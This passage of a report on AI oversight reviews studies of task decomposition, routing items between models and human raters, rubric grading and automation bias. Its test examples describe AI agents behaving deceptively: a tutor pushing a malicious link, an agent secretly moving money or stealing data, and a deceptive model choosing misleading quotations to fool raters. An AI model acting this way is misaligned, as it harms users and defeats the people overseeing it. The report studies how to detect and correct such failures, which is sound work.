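For the letter, a model might split the evaluation into four questions: whether the inflation rate is right, whether each resident's share of the loan is right, whether the hardship fund is open, and how the families will take the tone. It assigns the questions by topic or by its own confidence. It then looks up the inflation rate and finds it correct. The accountant reports that the share should be $83, the manager reports that the fund has closed, and several families say the letter sounds cold. If every part must pass before the letter goes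 out, it can't go out until these three problems are fixed.

Now suppose the model assigns the questions by confidence, and an outdated web page has made it 95% confident that the fund is open, so it never sends that question to the manager. The accountant's answer still stops the first draft, but the corrected draft goes out with an offer of help from a fund that doesn't exist. Because every part has to pass, a single wrong judgment can change the result, either by blocking a good letter or by approving one with a single fault. If evaluators judge each part correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they get all four parts right only 81% of the time, and all nine parts of a nine-part evaluation right only 63% of the time.

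An omitted question is harder to notice than a wrong answer. Suppose the residents' contracts require 60 days' notice of a rise and the letter gives 30. If the model leaves out a question about the notice period, the evaluators can answer every question correctly and the home will still break its contracts. Confidence scores can't reveal the problem, because they cover only the questions the model generated.

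Xu and colleagues trace the idea of splitting up hard questions to iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described in 2018 in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question, copies of a model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved model on harder questions. Factored cognition is the broader idea that people or models can do complex reasoning as many small, separate tasks. An early application in 2021 summarised whole books with human feedback, first summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. In the newer experiments on dividing oversight, a model does the splitting, so people depend on it to ask the right questions.

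### Sending the uncertain parts to people

Xu and colleagues tested subtask delegation on the questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into 8.9 subtasks on average and sent people the 20% of subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8. The table shows how many of the 122 test questions each method got right. The last column also includes questions from pilot rounds.

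| Collection | Questions | Raters alone | Delegation | GPT-5-mini alone | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 48.6% |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 32.6% |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 21.2% |
| Three deception collections | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 5.4% |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 | 20.0% |

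The large percentage differences between delegation and raters alone come from only a few questions. Delegation got two more questions right on FACTS Search (10 points), four more on QuALITY (25 points) and two more on Humanity's Last Exam (18 points), but five fewer on GPQA Diamond (41.7 points). Overall, it did worse than either the raters or the model alone. Without the deception questions, it did slightly better, with 36 of 105 right compared with 34 for the raters and 32 for the model, but that difference could easily be chance.

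The FACTS Search result is the most encouraging, because people did much of the work and the questions suit decomposition. Many of them chain several facts together, and a person can look up each fact separately. The two successes on Humanity's Last Exam also came from obscure questions that people could look up in pieces, including one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata. On QuALITY, people answered almost none of the subtasks. Xu and colleagues credit the decomposition with drawing attention to the relevant passages of long stories, but GPT-5-mini got just as many questions right without it. The gain over the raters may therefore only show that the model reads long stories better than they do.

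Most of the GPQA Diamond questions required expert knowledge and several clues that had to fit together, such as evidence about a molecule's structure and symmetry. On some of them, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9, sent none to people, and still reached the wrong final answer. On some logic puzzles from BIG-Bench, the model translated each character's statement into formal logic but left out the step of solving the puzzle.

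### Why delegation failed on deception

Delegation got every deception question wrong. The paper's introduction lists this as a gain of 0 points, but the appendix shows that accuracy was 0%.

The cause was how GPT-5-mini split the evaluations into subtasks. In one transcript, an AI tutor tries to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini split this evaluation into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently, and sent none to people. None of the subtasks in either case covered whether the tutor or the agent was behaving suspiciously.

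A confidence threshold could not have fixed this, since GPT-5-mini may have been right to be confident about the weeds. The final combined answers may not have addressed suspicion at all. About a third of the transcripts in the three collections were honest, so a judge who always answered "not suspicious" would probably have got some of the 17 right. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask about behaviour instead of content, for example whether the assistant's actions in each part of the conversation match its stated goal.

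The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether raters saw the model's answers to the subtasks. In its analysis of over-reliance, it states that they did not, and uses this to explain why delegation seemed to sway raters less than showing them the model's two most likely answers to the whole question. But according to the methods section and the appendix's description of the interface, each subtask displayed the model's answer and a confidence label. The description of the interface is probably more reliable, which leaves the apparently weaker influence of delegation unexplained.

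### Keeping the goal in view

Shi and colleagues revised the method to keep the subtasks connected to the purpose of the evaluation. Gemini first states the overall goal, then splits the task and explains how each subtask serves that goal. It answers each subtask several times and uses the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. The rater sees the high-confidence answers as suggestions to accept or edit, and answers the remaining subtasks. Gemini either splits the unresolved parts further or combines the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

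Accuracy on deception no longer fell sharply with delegation. On SHADE-Arena, raters judged 71.7% of the transcripts correctly with delegation and 61.0% without help. On Liar's Bench, they scored 48.0% with delegation and 46.9% without help. Stating the goal may have helped, but Shi and colleagues also used a different model and tested all their items, whereas Xu and colleagues had kept only those on which the model's confidence was lowest.

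Across all 3,163 test questions, raters with delegation scored 66.5%, compared with 64.6% for unaided raters and 64.9% for Gemini alone. Delegation therefore achieved complementarity with Gemini, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.0% by itself. The lead over Gemini also depends on one dataset, CulturalBench, where raters with delegation got about 71 more questions right than Gemini, compared with about 51 more overall. Unaided raters had already beaten Gemini on CulturalBench by four points. On FACTS Search, raters with delegation trailed Gemini by 12.5 points, but the comparison is unfair because Gemini could search the web when it worked alone but not when it prepared the subtasks.

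People also had the least left to answer on CulturalBench. Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. The raters mostly reviewed its work, and across all the datasets they corrected fewer of Gemini's errors with this help than without it. The CulturalBench result is therefore poor evidence about what happens when people answer the parts they know best.

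Even with the goal in view, a model's choice of subtasks can mislead raters. One item from Attune contains two replies to a user who worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art. Gemini asked which reply gave "more empathetic and detailed validation" of the user's concern, and pre-filled the second as the answer. All three assisted raters then chose the second reply, largely because Gemini had asked about empathy. The user and all three unaided raters had preferred the first, which engaged with the user's argument.

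Other questions have parts that nobody can answer separately. One asks for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer, neither of whom it names. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three raters received a different person as a starting point and ended with a different wrong director. One rater had seen Refn's name in the first round and dropped it in the second. A multi-step question is much easier to divide when someone can confirm the answer to each step before moving on to the next.

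### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no available evaluator can give the right answer to a question or to any useful part of it. For example, a patient's symptoms might come from the heart, the lungs, the nerves or the gut, and a cardiologist may be certain only that the heart is not the cause. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from answers that only rule out a possibility. They divide the possible answers among specialists instead of splitting the question.

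Suppose a model assigns 400 patients to four hospital departments, each with its own specialist. For each patient, the developer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks only whether the patient belongs in that specialist's department. On average, 100 answers will be yes, which identifies the right department, and 300 will be no, which rules out one department. The developer finds that the model chose the ruled-out department for 30 of those 300 patients.

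The model's choice can match the ruled-out department only when the model has chosen one of the three wrong departments. The developer picked the specialist at random, so the ruled-out department is equally likely to be any of those three and matches a wrong choice a third of the time. Each match therefore implies about three errors. Thirty matches among 300 patients imply about 90 errors, or an accuracy of about 70%. Counting how often the model avoided the ruled-out department would have greatly overestimated its accuracy, at 90%.

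With *K* possible answers, and *q* as the share of these cases in which the model avoided the ruled-out answer, the estimate is

accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1)(1 − *q*)

Ruling out an answer provides less information than giving the right one, so the developer needs more cases. In the example, the 300 negative answers leave a 95% range of roughly 60% to 80%. Matching the precision of one right answer takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* negative answers, where *K* is the number of possible answers and *A* is the model's accuracy. That is 3.9 in the example, but it would be 71 with 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20%. Yin and colleagues therefore also give formulas for combining the two kinds of answer, with more weight on the more precise estimate.

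They tested the method on several collections of questions. For medical abstracts sorted by disease, the estimated accuracy was 68.8% using only ruled-out answers and 70.4% using right answers. But they generated the specialists' answers from the answer keys, so the tests confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliable real specialists would be. The formula multiplies some of the specialists' mistakes. If the specialists in the example wrongly turned away ten of their own patients, and the model had placed seven of those ten correctly, the developer would count 37 matches among 310 patients and estimate an accuracy of 64%.

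The method also requires each possible answer to belong to one specialist's field, which is rarely true of open-ended work. It estimates accuracy over many cases but doesn't determine whether a particular answer is correct. It therefore suits developers who are testing or comparing models. Yin and colleagues, for example, used the estimate to choose among automatically designed AI agents. It would be little help to someone deciding whether to let an agent carry out a particular plan.

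### Rubrics that experts write and models apply

With a rubric, experts do the splitting in advance by writing a list of criteria, and a model checks each answer against it.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had physicians write 6,411 criteria for 1,536 medical questions. They linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to the passage of published evidence supporting it. To test their automated grader, they compared its judgements with those of three physicians who had not helped write the criteria. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies the criteria an answer meets and those it fails; a perfect score is 1.

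Over 1,296 judgements, the grader scored 0.930 against the physicians' majority view. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 when the researchers compared each one with the other two and used a fourth to settle disagreements. The grader therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its agreement was lowest, at 0.848, on whether an answer applied the evidence correctly to the patient, a question on which the physicians averaged only 0.801. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the grader might do better or worse on another model's answers.

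Agreement was much lower in other tests. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apply physicians' criteria from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. The models' majority verdict scored 0.681 against the physicians' majority. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a similar 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against individual physicians. The wording of the criteria may explain part of the gap. The HealthBench tests used 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested criteria written for particular cases. Physicians also disagree with each other on HealthBench, which limits how well any judge can do.

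Criteria can confuse a model in ways their writers would not expect. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response that consisted entirely of requests for more information. The model correctly explained that the response failed, then marked the criterion as met. Experts can reduce this risk by phrasing criteria so that "yes" always means the response did something right.

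A model can choose one reading of an ambiguous criterion without calling the experts back, but it can't determine whether they meant that reading. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the clauses on which the five judges disagreed most. For news summaries, this made the judges agree with each other more, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Disagreement among model judges is still an easy way to find the clauses that an expert should clarify.

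The developer also has to decide how to combine the results. If the letter's four parts count equally, a draft whose only fault is the loan calculation scores a seemingly acceptable 75%, even though it would overcharge every family. Zhao and colleagues weight criteria by clinical importance and give no points to an answer containing any error on a list of dangerous ones. The same rule would stop good prose from making up for a wrong payment. Adding up criteria also favors longer answers, which have more chances to meet them. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for more detailed answers, both models' scores rose.

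Like any decomposition, a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. The accountant and the manager could write criteria for the loan and the hardship fund and still forget the notice period. A final open question about whether anything else in the letter looks wrong would give the evaluator a chance to report problems the criteria missed.

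## How a model's advice changes the human's judgement

A router sends an item to a person because the person may know something the model doesn't. If the person sees the model's answer and copies it, the developer pays for an answer it already had.

Copying a model can raise a rater's average accuracy while making the rater less useful as a check on the model. Suppose a model is right on 75 of 100 sentences, and a rater working alone is right on 60, including 12 that the model gets wrong. If the rater starts copying the model, the rater's accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. But the rater no longer corrects the model on those 12 sentences, so a router gains nothing by consulting the rater.

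### Automation bias and under-reliance

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it.

Suppose the model wrongly tells the manager of the nursing home that the hardship fund is open, and links to the home's website. If the manager decides they must have misremembered the closure and approves the sentence, they have relied too much on the model. They also over-rely on it if it flags only the loan, and they correct the loan and post the letter without checking the rest for errors the model missed. The manager under-relies on the model if it correctly reports that each resident's share is $83, but they leave in $100 because they prefer a round number.

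Shi and colleagues trace the idea of automation bias to studies from 1998 and 1999 by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, including one set in highly automated cockpits. Operators in these studies deferred to an automated recommendation over their own correct judgement. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) relate automation bias to the more general habit of favouring information that fits what people already believe. An evaluator who expects a model to be right may look for reasons to agree with it.

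To measure these errors, researchers split the items by whether the model was right. If people over-rely on the model, they are less accurate than unaided people on the items it got wrong. Under-reliance shows up as mistakes on the items it got right. Errors of omission are harder to study this way, because most experiments give raters one item and one explicit question at a time. The closest examples are the failed attempts at subtask delegation on deception, because the model's questions left out the suspicious behaviour.

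### What to show a fact-checker

The routing rule in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues sent people 280 sentences on which the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, so its help might easily do harm. To find out which kinds of help were safe, the researchers split raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict, or its confidence. Every display included a warning that the information might be misleading.

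The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. The 45% is not among the published figures, but it follows from them.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Those plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it whether it was right or wrong. They gained about 15 points on the sentences it got right and lost about 16 on the sentences it got wrong. Raters who saw quotations without its reasoning or verdicts gained less when the AI was right but lost nothing when it was wrong.

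Whether advice raises a rater's overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right on the items in question. If *A* is that share, *g* the gain on items the model gets right and *l* the loss on items it gets wrong, then

change in accuracy = *A* × *g* − (1 − *A*) × *l*

The change is positive only if *A* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*), which is about 53% for the display with reasoning and verdicts. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so the display raised accuracy a little, though the increase could be due to chance. The same display would look much better on easy sentences, where the AI is nearly always right. A developer who tested it on all the sentences and then used it on the routed ones would expect too much from it.

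When the AI was wrong, seeing its verdict alone made raters less accurate, but not by a statistically significant amount. Seeing a verdict with a confidence score did produce significant over-reliance. This is surprising because the AI's confidence was 62% or less on all 280 sentences, so raters followed its advice even when they could see that it was unsure. Search results alone made no difference, which suggests that people benefited from the AI selecting the useful passages.

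Quotations may be harmless partly because an AI can find good evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. But the quotations raters saw were ones the AI had used to support its verdict, because Jain and colleagues took them from a run that had reached the AI's most common verdict on each sentence. Their AI made honest mistakes, whereas a deceptive model could choose genuine but misleading quotations to get a false sentence accepted. The experiment did not test whether raters would notice this.

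The evidence that verdicts with reasoning mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help them. When the AI was wrong, the harm was far too large to be chance, and it recurred when the researchers offered raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The benefit of quotations had a p-value of 0.023, which is weak evidence in a study that compares nine displays with unaided work. Among raters offered a bonus, those who saw quotations scored 72.4% and those who worked unaided scored 68.9%, a difference that could be chance.

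Raters still over-relied on the AI when they could earn the bonus. Unaided raters who could earn it were right on 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those who couldn't, so the bonus may have made them try harder. But raters who could earn the bonus did much worse on these sentences when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

### Practised raters

The ten groups were too small for a reliable majority vote on each sentence, so Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation-only condition with 264 people from the whole pool. On the 280 sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. Using these votes in place of unaided ones raised the accuracy of the whole routed system from 89.3% to 91.3%. The large gain from voting suggests that the raters had not all copied one verdict, because voting would then have added nothing.

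But the unaided votes came from an earlier round, and many of the later raters had practised since then. In a third round, unaided individuals scored 74.1% on the same 280 sentences, up from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment. Raters with quotations had scored only slightly higher, at 75.1%. The researchers acknowledge that practice may therefore explain much of the two-point gain.

In the third round, showing raters the AI's quotations made no detectable difference. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, fell to 70.0%. With majority votes, the routed system scored 90.3% when raters were unaided, 90.5% when they saw quotations and 88.9% when they saw everything. Perhaps practised raters were finding good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations helped them less and following its verdicts hurt them more. Developers should therefore retest their displays after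 training raters, even if the model has not changed.

### Showing candidate answers

Shi and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of a single verdict on raters by showing them several possible answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three answers for each item, with a short reason for every answer. The raters saw the answers in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence, and chose the final answer themselves.

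Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidates. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The next table shows these results as items per 1,000.

| | Unaided raters | Raters who saw candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and Sonnet right | 498 | 546 |
| Only raters right | 127 | 71 |
| Only Sonnet right | 155 | 107 |
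| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |

The raters made fewer mistakes of their own and corrected fewer of Sonnet's. These changes almost cancel out in the raters' own accuracy, but the lost corrections matter more when combining the raters with Sonnet, because Sonnet could already supply the right answers that the raters gained. An oracle router would score 72.4% with the assisted raters and 78.0% with the unaided ones.

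Subtask delegation showed the same pattern. On Gemini's errors, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, although overall accuracy rose by two points.

The candidates helped most on Diff-Aware, the questions about when treating groups differently is appropriate. The raters' accuracy on the test items rose from 38% to 69%. But Sonnet alone scored 84% there, so a developer would have gotten more accurate answers by using Sonnet's directly.

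On FACTS Search, the candidates lowered the raters' accuracy by 26 points. Sonnet wrote them without access to search, but it had access when the researchers measured its own accuracy. Without this dataset, the candidates would have raised overall accuracy by a little over one point. Across all datasets, the raters corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's errors when they saw the candidates. FACTS Search can account for at most about 30 of these, because the raters corrected only about 30 errors there without the candidates.

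When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. They could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they were not following its ranking. Its written reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have shared its preferences from the start. Shared preferences probably do not fully explain the result, because unaided groups were right on roughly 28% of the items Sonnet missed on Liar's Bench and 36% on Attune, although these figures are not exactly comparable.

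One Liar's Bench item shows how this undermines routing. A trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips, then tells its manager that the tips played a part in the decision. The reference answer is that the message is not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's candidates included a more persuasive case that the agent was hiding its real reasons, and all three raters who saw them called the message deceptive, though with only 50%, 25% and 50% confidence. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send the item to a person, who would have answered correctly only without seeing Sonnet's candidates.

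Accuracy also fell on tasks where a mistake could be dangerous. When raters saw candidates, their accuracy on detailed plans for unsafe household tasks fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, which suggests that the advice made them less cautious.

These comparisons do not establish that the candidates caused the changes. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record that participants were assigned at random. Only 11 people judged the household tasks unaided, while 21 judged them with candidates, so differences between individuals could have greatly affected the results. The researchers also found a case counted as over-reliance in which the reference answer was probably wrong. Assisted raters had agreed with the model that an agent was behaving suspiciously, and the transcript did contain the data theft the model had described. Still,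 the pattern matches what Jain and colleagues found with groups drawn from one pool.

Routing does not remove the harm. Shi and colleagues tested a rule that kept the model's answer unless an individual rater was more confident. The rule used the model's answer on 60–70% of items, so most of the improvement in the raters' answers did not affect the result. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate with raters who had seen candidates than with unaided raters.

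### When two suggestions helped

Xu and colleagues had more success on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. They showed 46 people the model's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was smaller with majority votes. Unaided groups got 43 of the 122 test questions right, assisted groups got 47, and the model got 46.

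Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance because the help did not enable people to correct the model. By Jain and colleagues' stricter definition, people did not over-rely on average, since they did no worse when the model was wrong than they had unaided.

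Participants still adopted one of the model's two suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong. They were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the other suggestion could still be correct. Those who rejected both suggestions were right 28.9% of the time, but they may have known more to begin with. People also tended to choose the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

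The benefit depended on how easy a suggestion was to check. Suggestions helped when they pointed to a passage in a long story that the reader could find and confirm. They did more harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where accepting an answer is much quicker than working it out. On FACTS Search, where people had the most to add, the number of correct majority votes fell from nine of 20 to six, the same number the model got right alone.

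Under-reliance persisted in these experiments too. In the fact-checking study, even raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdicts misjudged about one in seven of the sentences it got right. The people judging Wikipedia statements also trusted themselves too much when GPT-4o was confident. A general warning to trust the model less would therefore correct some errors and cause others.

### Looking for confirmation

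Raters might resist wrong advice better if they had more time and could check it against outside sources. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, then did about 20 minutes of online research. They knew GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Its accuracy was 75%.

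The participants scored 74%. A second group, who also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, scored 73%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who could earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants gained confidence in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims in the argument. A wrong argument can contain many true claims. For example, someone who repeats the division in the nursing home's loan calculation will find it correct, and may then feel surer of the wrong payment.

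Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the assisted groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, above all 106 assisted participants, and two scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who copied GPT-4 on every question would have scored 75%, so the narrower spread in the assisted groups is what one would expect if its advice pulled people's scores towards its own. The advice may therefore have raised the scores of weak participants and lowered those of strong ones. However, the unassisted group was very small, and its members were not randomly assigned.

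Participants rarely knew better than the model on these questions, because Recchia and colleagues chose subjects in which participants would have little knowledge that GPT-4 lacked. They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that some of the success came from people answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, with little need to question it closely. Another possible explanation is that harder questions led to longer conversations. If the first explanation is correct, participants were deciding for themselves which questions to leave to the model, and the gain would shrink as models learned the facts that only people had known.

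### Physicians and a failing AI

Professional knowledge does not always protect people from bad advice. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of 48 physicians, published that November in *npj Digital Medicine*. The physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers reduced in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

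Physicians who copied the AI throughout the final stage would have got every case wrong, so the 58% means that they often overrode it. But only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. A reviewer can reject individual answers without realising that the whole system has failed, and so may never report the failure.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of a harder task. In the final stage, the researchers deliberately gave the physicians mismatched sounds and images, which may have made the cases more difficult. Neely gives no figure for physicians working without the AI. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so suddenly or completely. Recchia and colleagues cite similar evidence from pathology, a 2024 study by Rosbach and colleagues that observed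 confirmation bias when people worked with AI.

### Arguments for both sides

One possible remedy is to give people the best case for each answer. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four difficult questions each, three that GPT-3.5 got right and one that it got wrong. Everyone could question the model freely, but half first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

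| | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| People who read both arguments | 73% |
| People who did not | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. On the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, however, people who read both arguments were more accurate than those who did not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. In a related experiment by Kenton and colleagues, seeing both sides also made weaker models acting as judges more accurate when a stronger model was wrong, but less accurate when it was right.

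Jain and colleagues tested a similar display as one of their ten conditions. Raters saw one complete case that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They did about as well as unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but no better when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the unaided 67.3%. The researchers had not trained their AI to argue both sides, and the display contained twice as much text as the next longest, which may have led many raters to ignore it.

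The two experiments are easier to reconcile because they used different baselines. In the first, people who read both arguments did better on wrong answers than people who had talked to the model without reading both. The second compared raters with people who had no help. Opposed arguments may therefore prevent some of the damage from one-sided advice, but not help people do better than they would alone. If so, a developer who wants independent judgements on routed items could get the same protection more simply by showing no advice.

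### Judging before seeing advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance. It is meant to make people think about the case themselves, so they notice when the advice conflicts with their own reasons. Shi and colleagues recommend trying it in oversight but have not tested it.

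The physician study offers evidence against the idea that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer makes people resist a failing AI. One group judged each heart sound first. According to Neely, this did not improve their performance, and in the final stage they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The study had only 48 physicians, so the 13-point difference is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the result gives a developer no reason to expect it to help.

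Everyone in the GPT-3.5 experiment also answered first, and most still moved towards the model's answer. On average, the probability they gave that answer rose from about 53% to about 81%. Recchia and colleagues had no group that saw the advice immediately, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have deferred even more without answering first.

Judging first also lets the developer record the initial answer and use it even if the person later changes their mind. This preserves the independent judgement required for routing, as the delayed alerts did in the German breast-screening study.

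The first answer is worth keeping only if the person knew something about the subject. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, first answers were right 55% of the time and final ones 71%, so a developer who used the first answers would have lost most of the benefit of the advice. On other subjects, the first answers may be more accurate. Suppose the manager of the nursing home checks 20 claims about services and 20 about loan payments, then reviews each one with the model's advice.

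| | First answers right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about services | 19 | 15 |
| Claims about loan payments | 11 | 17 |
| Total | 30 | 32 |

Using the manager's first answers about services and final answers about loans would get 36 of the 40 right. Someone who looked only at the totals would use the final answers for both. The developer can learn which answers to use for each topic from past claims with known answers, by counting how often advice changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often it did the reverse.

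Judging first also takes time, because the person has to do the whole task before getting any help. When the router sends an item to someone because of what they know, the developer is paying for that unaided work. If the manager first says that the fund has closed and then changes the answer after seeing the website, the developer should check who updated the page and when.

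## Detecting work given to the wrong evaluator

A developer who has tested both evaluators and chosen a sensible rule for routing items between them will still send some to the wrong evaluator. Few of these mistakes show up in the system's ordinary records, so the developer has to look for them deliberately.

### Kinds of misassignment

Suppose the manager and a model share the job of checking the nursing home's letters. An assignment can fail in the following ways.

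| What happened | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model kept an item that a person would have judged correctly | The model approves the sentence about the closed hardship fund | Send claims about services to the manager |
| A person got an item that the model would have judged correctly | The manager approves the $100 a month, which the model had rejected | Leave loan calculations to the model |
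| Neither had the knowledge | Both approve 30 days' notice, although the contracts require 60 | Find someone who knows the contracts |

The last row is a misassignment only if someone available, such as the home's lawyer, knows the contracts.

A developer can't tell from a wrong verdict alone which row it belongs in. To find out, the developer has to ask the other evaluator to judge the same item without seeing the first verdict, and repeat this on several similar items because one right answer might be luck.

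Items that went to a person but should have stayed with the model are fairly easy to find. The router usually runs the model on every item to measure its confidence, so the developer already has the model's verdict to compare with the person's, and an expert only has to settle the disagreements. Items that the model keeps have no human verdict to compare with.

### Why confident errors stay hidden

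Researchers call this gap the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known right answer. When a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such records learns how often released defendants reoffend, which may differ a lot from the rate among all defendants.

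Routing creates the same gap. Suppose a model judges 800 of 1,000 sentences itself because its confidence is above 90%, and raters judge the other 200 and correct 50 errors. The developer knows that the model was wrong on 25% of the uncertain sentences, but has learned nothing about the 800. If the model was wrong on 5% of those, it made 40 errors that nobody saw, almost as many as the raters corrected. Retraining the router on these records would not help it catch confident errors, because the records include none.

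Statisticians often correct for uneven checking by giving extra weight to items that were unlikely to be checked. This works only if every item had some chance of being checked, and items above the router's threshold had none. Letting people choose extra items to check does not fully solve the problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is worse when the person deciding sees information missing from the records. If the manager picks sentences on a hunch, the developer cannot tell how the sentences she picked differ from the rest.

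De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling the gap with expert judgement: when experts almost always make the same decision about a type of case, the developer treats that decision as the right answer. They tested this on records from a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The method made little difference when they used the real outcomes. In partly simulated data where every dismissal was correct, it fixed a model that did badly on calls nobody had investigated. That failure did not show up in the investigated calls.

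This is reasonable if the consistent party is an expert. But applying it to a model's consistent verdicts would count every confident error as correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, accepted the same 39 unsafe household tasks in all five tries.

### Random double assignment

The most direct remedy is to pick a random sample of the items the model judged confidently and have a person judge them too, without seeing the model's verdicts. An expert then decides which verdict was right. Because the sample is random, it represents all the items the model judged confidently.

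The number of checks needed depends on how rare the errors are. If 2% of the model's verdicts are wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is 0.98ⁿ. For 149 checks this is 4.9%, so the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If 300 checks find no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be only 4.9%. As a shortcut, after *n* checks with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

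One error in 149 checks proves that errors exist but gives little idea of how common they are, since the 95% range for the error rate runs from almost zero to 3.7%. The total number of items barely affects these figures. A sample of 300 measures the error rate about as precisely for five million items as for 5,000, although a 1% error rate would mean 50,000 errors in the larger set.

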